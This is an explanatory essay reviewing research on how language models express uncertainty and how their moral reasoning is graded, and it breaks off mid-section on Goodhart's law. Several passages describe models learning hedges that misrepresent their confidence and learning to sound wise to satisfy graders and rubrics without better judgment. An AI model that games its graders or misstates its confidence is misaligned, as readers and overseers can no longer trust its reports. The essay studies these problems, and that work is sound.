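Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review research of this kind and distinguish between the calibration and the resolution of stated confidence. If a calibrated speaker is 75% sure of each of 100 claims, about 75 of them are true. Resolution, which Steyvers and Peters call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones, and even a perfectly calibrated speaker can have none.

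### Two calibrated speakers

Suppose Ann and Ben each judge 100 yes-or-no statements, half of which are true. Ann gives every statement a 50% chance of being true. Ben gives fifty statements a 90% chance, and 45 of them are true. He gives the other fifty a 10% chance, and 5 of them are true. Both are calibrated, but only Ben shows any knowledge of the individual statements, since Ann could have given her answers without reading them.

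The difference shows up in their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. Ann is off by 0.5 every time, so she scores 0.25. Ben is off by 0.1 on 90 statements and by 0.9 on 10, so he scores (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09.

To see where a score comes from, group the statements by the probability the speaker gave them. The score then splits into three parts:

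Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of statements in that group that are true. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share true in each group and the share true overall. Uncertainty is the overall share of true statements times the share of false ones, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it is the same for everyone who judges these statements. The table adds Carl, who sorts the statements exactly as Ben does but gives probabilities of 100% and 0%.

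| Speaker | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Carl | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Carl is overconfident and Ann isn't, but anyone who had to act on the statements would do much better to listen to Carl.

Researchers often measure resolution by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets more confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Ann scores 0.5, the same as chance, and Ben and Carl both score 0.9.

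Ann resembles the adviser who tells every letter writer that it depends. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point about language models. If a model hedges every answer equally, its hedges may match its overall error rate, but the user learns nothing from them about any particular answer.

### Hedges that models write unprompted

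Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges models produce when nobody asks how sure they are. They gave five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For instance, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Anyone who answers the second version has to guess which chief it means, so a hedge would be appropriate.

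The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones, but the share of wrong answers they hedged did not rise significantly (from 22.3% to 27.3%). They noted missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 in favor of an error. About 44% of all answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones. But the AUROC was 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would have accepted 75.3% of the errors.

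The exact figures may not carry over to other settings. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The two raters also agreed only moderately about uncertainty at first (a kappa of 0.498), then reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring again.

### Comparing the words with the confidence

A model that gives a wrong answer without hedging may be confident, or it may just not express its uncertainty. To tell which, researchers need an estimate of its confidence that doesn't rely on its self-reports.

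The usual method is to ask the same question many times. If a model names Woody Allen as a film's director in 11 of 20 attempts, its confidence in that answer is 0.55. Researchers can also use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, or its internal activations. A second language model then rates how decisive the answer sounds, from 0 to 1. The answer is faithful if the two numbers match:

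faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If a model's confidence is 0.55, "It was Woody Allen" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.55, while "It was possibly Woody Allen" has a decisiveness of about 0.5 and scores 0.95. The score doesn't depend on who directed the film, so a model that gives the same wrong name 20 times and states it flatly is perfectly faithful.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 16 models and ten sets of questions. They averaged faithfulness across confidence levels, weighting each level equally, so a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many hardly hedged, even when their answers varied a lot from one attempt to the next. With the best of several prompts asking them to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. Liu and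 colleagues also wrote longer prompts telling models to reflect on their own confidence, and these improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's hedges are more informative. Suppose a model put "possibly", which has a decisiveness of 0.5, in front of every claim. Its wording would differ from its confidence by 0.5 at either extreme and by nothing in the middle, or by 0.25 on average. It would therefore score 0.75, higher than all 16 models even with their best prompts. Scores that rise toward 0.75 may show only that a model has started to hedge more.

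Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, came closer to measuring whether different hedges mean different things. A model might use "perhaps" when it is more confident than a person would be, which would do no harm if it did so consistently and readers learned what it meant. So they calculated a model's average confidence when it used each hedge, based on repeated sampling, without considering how people understand the hedge. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

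Average confidence differed little from one hedge to another. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was only 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. The confidence that a hedge indicated also changed with the subject. For GPT-5, predictions of confidence based on the hedge were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set, but 0.26 on questions from a different one.

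Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another, with a correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options, and without it the correlation fell to 0.27. Much of the information was therefore in whether Qwen3-32B hedged at all, and its choice between "probably" and "possibly" added little.

Liu and Cohan also gave four models a prompt telling them that they had good insight into their own uncertainty. Similar prompts had raised faithfulness scores in earlier work, but here the models' hedges became *less* distinct from one another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the spread fell from 22% of the mean to 15%. We would expect this if the prompt made models hedge more but not choose their hedges more carefully.

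### Models that learn to sound hesitant

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, often with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check that". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this hesitant language goes with lower confidence. They compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained further on two million worked solutions to math and science problems, written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

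The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Here confidence is an estimate from the model's activations and word probabilities. (The faithfulness scores aren't comparable with those in *MetaFaith*, because Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range of confidence that each model actually used.)

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
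| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| After reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| After reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Both models came to sound much less sure, while their estimated confidence rose slightly. Their training text contained another model's hesitations, and the smaller models seem to have learned to imitate that wording without becoming any less confident.

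However, the meaning of "confidence" here is debatable. Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways, which often disagreed about the same text. Across their main experiments, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities, but only at 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling. A phrase like "let me check that" may also be part of solving the problem rather than a report of doubt, just as a careful accountant checks sums that are almost certainly right. The hesitation may therefore help the model, but readers shouldn't take it as a sign that the model is unsure.

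### What models could say about their own answers

A model can hedge poorly and still have information about when it is wrong. According to Steyvers and Peters, the probabilities that a model assigns to its words consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states when asked. In a survey of published results, Yona and colleagues found that the best available signals of confidence typically reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues studied reached 0.56. These figures come from different models and questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the wording leaves out a lot of usable information.

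A model's confidence is still far from a perfect guide to whether its answer is correct. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers too. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of them. They therefore want models to give doubtful answers with an honest hedge instead of withholding them.

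Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B the same questions repeatedly and measured how often answers with a given level of consistency were right. They then trained the models to state that frequency as their confidence. On new questions from the same subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 on average, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy shrank by 0.57. On grade-school math problems, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The model became better at judging its answers even though it didn't answer significantly more questions correctly.

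The improvement was smaller in medicine and law, which the training had left out. Models trained to give their confidence as a percentage also did not reliably get better at saying which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not reliably improve the percentages. A person who had gained real insight into their own knowledge would presumably improve at both. Training on both tasks together worked better.

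In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained three models to express uncertainty in words instead of numbers. They inserted hedges into each model's own answers to match how consistent those answers were, then trained the model on the result. Faithfulness rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points for the model they examined most closely. Using "possibly" every time would score 0.75, so these scores alone don't show that the hedges became informative. The sample answers suggest that they did, since they range from "certain" to "unlikely" depending on the question. But one answer to a question about who directed the film *Two of Us* says only that it is unlikely that Bryan Elsley did, which may accurately reflect the model's confidence but is an odd reply to someone who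 wants to know the director.

Some newer methods reward a model during training for stating its confidence honestly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that 1 or 0 and the model's stated confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the average penalty is lowest when stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it says 60%, but only 0.20 if it says 100%. The model also can't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence, because they score 0.

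Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models mainly for stating a confidence that matched their consistency over repeated attempts. Among the answers that did this well, training gave more weight to those where the model had also correctly predicted how well it would do. They report results up to 63% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a loss of accuracy. A separate language model then rewrites the answer, choosing hedges to fit the model's numerical confidence. These hedges only put a number into words, but they can still be more useful to a reader than hedges the model picked up from other people's writing.

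### Whether hedging pays

Training is likely to remove honest hedges if the people and models that grade answers mark them down. Developers commonly train language models with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this kind of training may be why models tend not to express uncertainty. An early study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found that a reward model scored plain statements highest, and that human annotators were biased against hedges but not in favor of emphatic certainty.

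Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five newer reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. A good grader would score this hedge lower on right answers and higher on wrong ones. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

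Fein and colleagues partly corrected this by finding and removing the activation pattern that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones. Afterward, the reward models tended to prefer plain answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they had judged incorrectly. So the reward models also contained some information about their own reliability, which a general penalty on hedging had obscured.

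Not all automated graders penalize hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined ratings by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, of answers about images. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise reports that reward models favor vague statements more than people do.

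These results may not conflict, because they involve different kinds of hedges. "I'm not entirely sure" is an admission of ignorance about a question with a definite answer. The hedges in the image descriptions were mostly phrases like "appears to be" and "suggests", which sound careful and observant. A model trained on both kinds of feedback could learn to sound thoughtful while avoiding admissions of ignorance, which would be especially misleading to readers who treat hedges as a sign of wisdom.

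Hedges seem to affect users differently depending on where they appear. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" in a model's search answers made users' own answers more accurate. The hedges also made users less confident in the model and less willing to act on its answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes another study in which appropriate expressions of uncertainty increased trust and satisfaction, compared with too little or too much confidence.

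*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much placement matters. People worked with an AI partner and decided whether to accept what it did on each turn. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns that were wrong, people accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. The researchers also tried placing hedges according to the model's own uncertainty. This flagged 29 wrong turns but also 13 correct ones, and it had no significant effect on acceptance. If anything, people accepted fewer correct turns as well as fewer wrong ones. (The experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.)

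### Questions without an answer key

All of this research depends on questions whose answers someone can look up, or at least on answers that clearly agree or disagree with one another. Yona and colleagues explicitly set aside contested claims and cases of real ambiguity, which include most of what people write to advice columns about. A researcher couldn't calculate a Brier score for "Ralph should probably pay his share of the headstone" without knowing whether Ralph should pay.

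Some parts of a piece of advice can still be scored. For example, an adviser might predict whether Dawn would accept a smaller share, and researchers could check by asking her. Good calibration on such predictions would make an adviser more useful. But an adviser could predict exactly how everyone in the family would react and still give Ralph selfish advice.

Measuring faithfulness doesn't require an answer key, so researchers could do it for dilemmas too. They could ask a model 20 times whether Ralph should pay. If it said yes 11 times and no nine times, a flat "yes" would misrepresent how settled its advice was. This test would catch some cases where a model sounds more certain or more doubtful than its repeated answers warrant.

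But a model can give the same advice every time out of habit. If it recommended compromise in all 20 answers about Willa's children, even for the child whose sibling was exploiting them, it could sound certain and count as perfectly faithful, but the advice would still be bad. The measure can also penalize good judgment. A thoughtful person might conclude every time that Ralph should pay, but say so with hesitation because it is unfair that Dawn never asked him. The measure would count that hesitation as unfaithful because the person's conclusion never changes, even though the hesitation might be the wisest part of the answer.

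## Moral reasoning graded against written rubrics

A moral philosopher can list what a good answer should consider even when nobody can look up the answer, as with whether Ralph should pay for the headstone. Researchers have started using such lists, called rubrics, to grade language models' moral reasoning. The criteria are more specific than the markers in Grossmann's interviews. For example, a grader might look for the risk that a particular person will sue, whereas Grossmann's raters would have accepted any second viewpoint. But a model could still list all the right considerations without being able to weigh them, which means judging how much each one matters in this case and deciding on that basis.

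### How an answer earns points

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with rubrics written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. In 59% of the dilemmas the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act itself. Each rubric has 20 to 49 criteria, weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). As with the Defining Issues Test, the verdict earns no points, but here the models have to come up with the considerations themselves. A second language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer gets 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one.

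One of the dilemmas is about the leader of a research group that has published a high-profile paper. Nobody can reproduce the results, the evidence is inconclusive, and the first author objects to a retraction. Here are two invented answers:

> Scientific integrity matters, and other researchers may be relying on the paper. A retraction could also damage the first author's career. The first author might sue for defamation, which is a reason to take legal advice first. The leader should balance all of these concerns and look for a solution that respects everyone.

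> I wouldn't retract yet. A failed replication doesn't prove the result is wrong, and a retraction is hard to undo. But other labs are relying on this paper now, so I would publish a warning this week and ask an outside lab to repeat the work. If that replication fails too, I would retract, even if the first author still objects.

The table shows their grades on a rubric of five criteria. The first two are shortened from the real rubric, and the other three are invented. An answer earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the behavior it describes.

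| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the legal consequences and explains how they affect the reasoning | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes explicit how the conclusion follows from the considerations | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions researchers who rely on the paper | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions the first author's career | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suggests hiding the failed replications | −3 | 3 | 3 |
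| Total | 11 | 8 | 8 |

Both answers score 73, but only the second gives the leader a recommendation and a reason for it. The first could gain the missing three points by adding, "Because integrity outweighs these other concerns, the leader should retract." A strict judge might want more, since that sentence ranks integrity above the other concerns without explaining why.

In the full benchmark, 39% of the criteria reward identifying considerations and 24% reward explaining how they interact. Chiu and colleagues graded the reasoning that 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote before answering. For some companies' models, they had only a summary of this reasoning. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% of those about identifying considerations and 47.9% of those about explaining how they interact.

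The last two figures are close, and the published scores imply that they correlate at about 0.99 across the models. This may be because listing and weighing are nearly the same ability, or because a model that writes more has more chances to meet both kinds of criteria. In three families of models, the smallest version scored highest, and Chiu and colleagues suggest this is because small models have to spell out more of their steps. They therefore also report length-corrected scores.

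The rubrics do mark down some answers that sound balanced but lack substance. Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32.3% of the criteria about helping someone through the dilemma, because it often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without giving concrete steps. A rater checking whether answers sought compromise would have given these credit.

Chiu and colleagues also asked experts to write weak, medium and strong analyses of 30 dilemmas, and the scores distinguished the three levels. Strong analyses that argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55), so the rubrics don't seem to favor one side. But even the strong analyses fell well short of meeting every criterion. They met about 54% of the weighted criteria if scores run from 0 to 100, as the paper's description says, or about 77% if they run from −1 to 1, as its formula implies. A model that scores well below 100 may therefore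 still be reasoning as well as an expert.

### Picking out what matters

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that ready-made dilemmas spare the model much of the work of picking out the morally relevant facts. Someone who writes a dilemma about theft has already left out irrelevant details, such as the weather, and used a word that signals wrongdoing. In real life, people have to identify the relevant facts themselves.

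Kilov and colleagues gave 12 published dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug, to six models and 22 members of the public. Each respondent listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points of importance among them, explained why they mattered, recommended an action, and said what other information would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and said which was better on each task.

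The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In one, Ethan visits the home of a family that wants to adopt a rescue cat. The text mentions that he is bisexual, that it has rained, that a train is passing, and that the family's three children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them and try to hug him. He reports what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what he should do now, and a good answer has to address the possible neglect of the children.

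The table shows how often raters preferred a model's answer to a person's on the first task, which was to pick out the relevant features. The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients, and a dash means the rate did not differ significantly from 50%.

| Model | Published dilemmas | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
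| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

The results for weighing the facts were similar. On the published dilemmas, three models did better than people at dividing the 100 points, with GPT-4o preferred about 57% of the time. On the new scenarios, none did better, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (42%) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (46%) did worse. No model differed significantly from people in explaining its reasons or reaching a clear conclusion. So models could do worse than people at choosing and ranking the facts even when their arguments sounded as good.

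The human answers weren't typical, however, because the researchers chose the best of four to six responses to each published dilemma and selected answers to the new scenarios in a similar way. They used each model's first response, which makes the models' results on the published dilemmas more impressive. This difference in selection doesn't explain the drop on the new scenarios. But the new scenarios also had different respondents and mostly British raters instead of mostly North American ones, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with buried facts.

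Professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios, and raters didn't prefer their answers to the public's on any of the five tasks. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with problems like Ethan's, or members of the public can't tell when it does.

A model could do well on the published dilemmas by imitation, since they may have been in its training data. The new scenarios are harder to answer that way because their wording doesn't hint at the answer. At least some ordinary people handle them well, though the way the answers were selected makes it impossible to say how many. The models tested are all several generations old, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

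### The facsimile problem and how to test for it

Even a model that notices Ethan's real problem might be reproducing a pattern from stories about neglected children. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* explains that the design of language models doesn't guarantee that the process behind an answer resembles the reasoning in it. More good answers of the same kind therefore do little to show competence, because a good imitation would produce them too.

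Haas and colleagues add two further difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, whose importance changes with context. People around the world also disagree about morality, so a model that serves all of them can't be held to one group's standard.

They propose combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is designed to make an imitator fail. For instance, a tester could leave the retraction dilemma almost unchanged but add that the first author has admitted to inventing the data. A model that still recommends waiting for another replication is following the familiar version of the dilemma. A confirmatory test checks for behavior that competence would predict, such as advice that becomes more cautious as the evidence against the paper gets weaker.

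Stanford University's *Moral evaluations*, a set of class notes on the roadmap, records the question of whether people could prove their competence by the same standard. They probably couldn't with written answers alone. But we also know how people treat their friends and whether they keep their promises when doing so requires a sacrifice, and we rarely have comparable evidence about a model.

### The case that rubrics underrate models

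Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the pessimism about models' moral reasoning has gone too far in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Lazar also co-wrote Kilov and colleagues' study.) They point out that the philosophers behind *MoReBench* listed everything a grader should look for, while the models wrote ordinary analyses. A good analysis leaves things out, so an omission doesn't show that the model couldn't have thought of the point.

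They therefore asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. For 100 dilemmas, a language model then checked whether each point in the philosophers' rubric also appeared in the tested model's. The table compares the results with scores for ordinary analyses of the same dilemmas.

| Model | Score for ordinary analysis | Share of the philosophers' rubric captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
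| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

This is good evidence that models know of many considerations that they leave out of their analyses. It is weaker evidence of how well they weigh those considerations. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, listed nearly as many of the philosophers' considerations as the leading models did, but its analyses scored about 16 points lower. Longer lists also have more chances to match, and in a related comparison GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma while the philosophers wrote about 23. Comparing the philosophers' rubric with one that the model wrote for a *different* dilemma would help show how many criteria match only because they are generic.

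Zhu and Lazar next looked for points that appeared only in the philosophers' rubrics or only in the models'. They chose the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, but the models' rubrics still had 2.26 times as many. About 59% of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom, framing or epistemic humility, compared with 33% of the philosophers'. Consequences, harms and benefits made up 15% of the models' unique points and 36% of the philosophers'.

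For example, in one dilemma a music journalist must decide whether to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher pointed out that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that the rest of the band may be blameless. The points found only in GPT-5.4's answer were that the investigation was unfinished, that the journalist might be biased as a lifelong fan, and that consulting an editor would be sensible. These points are reasonable, and the one about bias is specific to the case. But across the dilemmas, much of what the models added resembles the markers that wisdom researchers score, and those points are the easiest to reuse across dilemmas.

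The last part of the argument is that the philosophers' criteria are too narrow. Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, a criterion should cover what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 flagged many criteria as breaking this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The revision changed 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria seem unfair. One requires an answer to mention that refusing medication would leave a therapist unsure how to proceed, which a thoughtful adviser could easily leave out. But the new wording is often easier to satisfy with a general remark. Another criterion concerns someone who may have taken contaminated drugs. It originally required the answer to mention that calming techniques would help more if the symptoms came from a panic attack. The new version requires recognizing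 uncertainty about the cause and weighing calming techniques against the chance of an emergency. That is probably better medical advice, but an answer can now earn the points without explaining what would follow from each possible cause.

In the retraction dilemma, a small difference in wording changed whether an answer by DeepSeek V3.2 passed. The answer failed the philosopher's criterion about legal consequences, which requires an explanation of how they affect the reasoning, but passed a model-written criterion that requires only an acknowledgment of the legal risks. Only the extra requirement tests whether the answer weighs the consequences, and Zhu and Lazar treat it as a reason human criteria are harder to meet.

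After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can organize moral considerations well. But the new criteria may no longer distinguish models that weigh considerations well from those that only list them well. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the argument, and that their results don't show whether models judge for the right reasons.

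They are right that the low scores were weak evidence of incompetence, and the experts' own imperfect scores support them. RIET Lab found something similar with its own small benchmark, where much of twelve models' low scoring came from the output format and the framing of the task. But the high scores are also weak evidence of competence, because they too depend on the wording of the criteria. Developers also use rubrics as training rewards, so the problem extends beyond testing.

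### Questioning each step

Researchers can avoid fixed lists by asking a model to defend its own argument. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, nine models gave open-ended verdicts on 200 dilemmas. A language model then identified the type of each argument and asked the standard critical questions for that type. If a model argues that the leader should retract because other labs will otherwise waste money, the questions would include how likely that is, what the evidence is, and whether retracting would also have bad consequences. Two language models scored whether the replies were believable, relevant and sufficient.

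Overall, 18.2% of the defenses failed on at least one measure, but two models accounted for two-thirds of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its defenses and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while GPT-5.4 failed in only 1.0%. Models mostly failed by qualifying a claim after someone had challenged it, and rarely by contradicting themselves. Replies with weak grounds used words like "might" about 50% more often than other replies, and 27% of them expressed personal doubt, compared with 19% of the others.

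Those words would have raised the score in Grossmann's interviews. The researchers here acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish a model that backs away from every challenge from one that narrows its claim in response to a good objection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have been evasive, or it may have been the most honest of the nine models about dilemmas the researchers chose for their ambiguity.

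The researchers conclude that their results disconfirm the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, which predicts that an imitator will fail once someone challenges the steps of its argument. That conclusion seems too quick, because training data contain many objections and replies that an imitator could learn from. The researchers themselves cite evidence that leading models are more persuasive in live debate than well-prepared human experts.

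They did not test people. Ordinary people might well do worse than the models, because someone can be right that a friend deserves an apology and still be unable to answer five questions about why.

The researchers also compared the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict with the justification it gave afterward, which bears more directly on imitation. Depending on the model, the two used the same type of argument in only 58% to 80% of dilemmas, and the justifications appealed to consequences about twice as often as the earlier reasoning did. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since a single language model classified all the arguments. But a reader who saw only the justification could easily misjudge what the model had considered.

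### Keeping a verdict steady

A model that weighs considerations should reach the same verdict when only the wording changes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tests this with three situations in which an AI agent has to act or hold back. In one, the agent detects a leak at an industrial site. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause serious harm. The researchers worded each situation five ways without changing the morally relevant facts, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times. They also wrote versions in which everyone involved agreed on what the agent should do.

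The researchers checked whether the verdict stayed the same across wordings, moved in one direction as the stakes rose, was more predictable than a coin flip, and matched the agreed option when there was one. No model passed all four checks in all three situations. With the stakes held constant, rewording changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest change was more than 50 points.

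GPT-5.4 had defended its verdicts best under questioning but had the lowest overall coherence score (0.53 out of 1). It could evidently give good reasons for a verdict that it might not have reached if the question had been worded differently.

Passing this test doesn't require weighing considerations either. Several smaller models scored very well on the chemical leak scenario by deferring to the site's engineer no matter how high the stakes were. The researchers warn that training models to score well could encourage this rigidity. They report no results for people, so we can't tell how an ordinary employee would do on the same 25 versions of the leak.

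In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a related test for which some human evidence exists. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, to pick the worse wrong in each of many pairs. If a model rates betrayal worse than cheating and cheating worse than insults, it should also rate betrayal worse than insults. Under a lenient standard, 36 of 60 sets of choices fit a single ranking. But reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

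Averaging hid the differences between sets of choices. In the pooled results, four of the five models had a tidy ranking with physical harm as the worst wrong, much like most people's. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. A benchmark that reports only averages could therefore make a model appear to have stable values that it didn't show in any single set.

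Wasson and colleagues cite research finding that people's moral judgments fit consistent rankings, so ordinary people seem to pass this basic test of consistency. But their choices can also reverse depending on order and framing. A model could pass by applying a memorized ranking, so the researchers treat consistency as necessary for weighing values but not as proof of it. They read each choice from the first word of the answer, before any written reasoning, and models might do better if they could reason first.

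### Turning the question around

The simplest of these tests only rewords the question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas, whichever way the question was worded. Such a model could answer "no" to both "Should Ralph pay his share?" and "Should Ralph refuse to pay his share?", so its advice would depend on how Ralph asked. The people in the study did not show this bias.

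Ordinary people generally pass this test, and many models have failed it. A model that gives opposite advice about the same facts can't have decided by weighing them, however many it can list. Passing is much less informative, because an imitator with a fixed opinion about headstones would also pass. Developers could also remove the bias by training a model on both versions of each question, without making it any better at deciding whether Ralph should pay.

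## Training a model on the text that graders see

Developers could train a model to show the markers of wise reasoning, just as they could train away a bias toward answering "no". In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader gives points for admitting uncertainty and mentioning a second viewpoint, the model will learn to do both more often. Its judgment may also improve, but no one can tell from the score whether it has.

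Goodhart's law is the main reason for pessimism. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him and describes four mechanisms behind the law that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Some of these mechanisms do much more damage than others.

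### Picking the highest score

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. For wise reasoning, the simplest case is someone who collects many answers to a letter and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that

score = wisdom + skill at sounding wise

and that the two parts are independent, centered on zero, and normally distributed (they follow a bell curve). The average wisdom of answers with a given score is then

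expected wisdom = score × variance of wisdom / (variance of wisdom + variance of skill)

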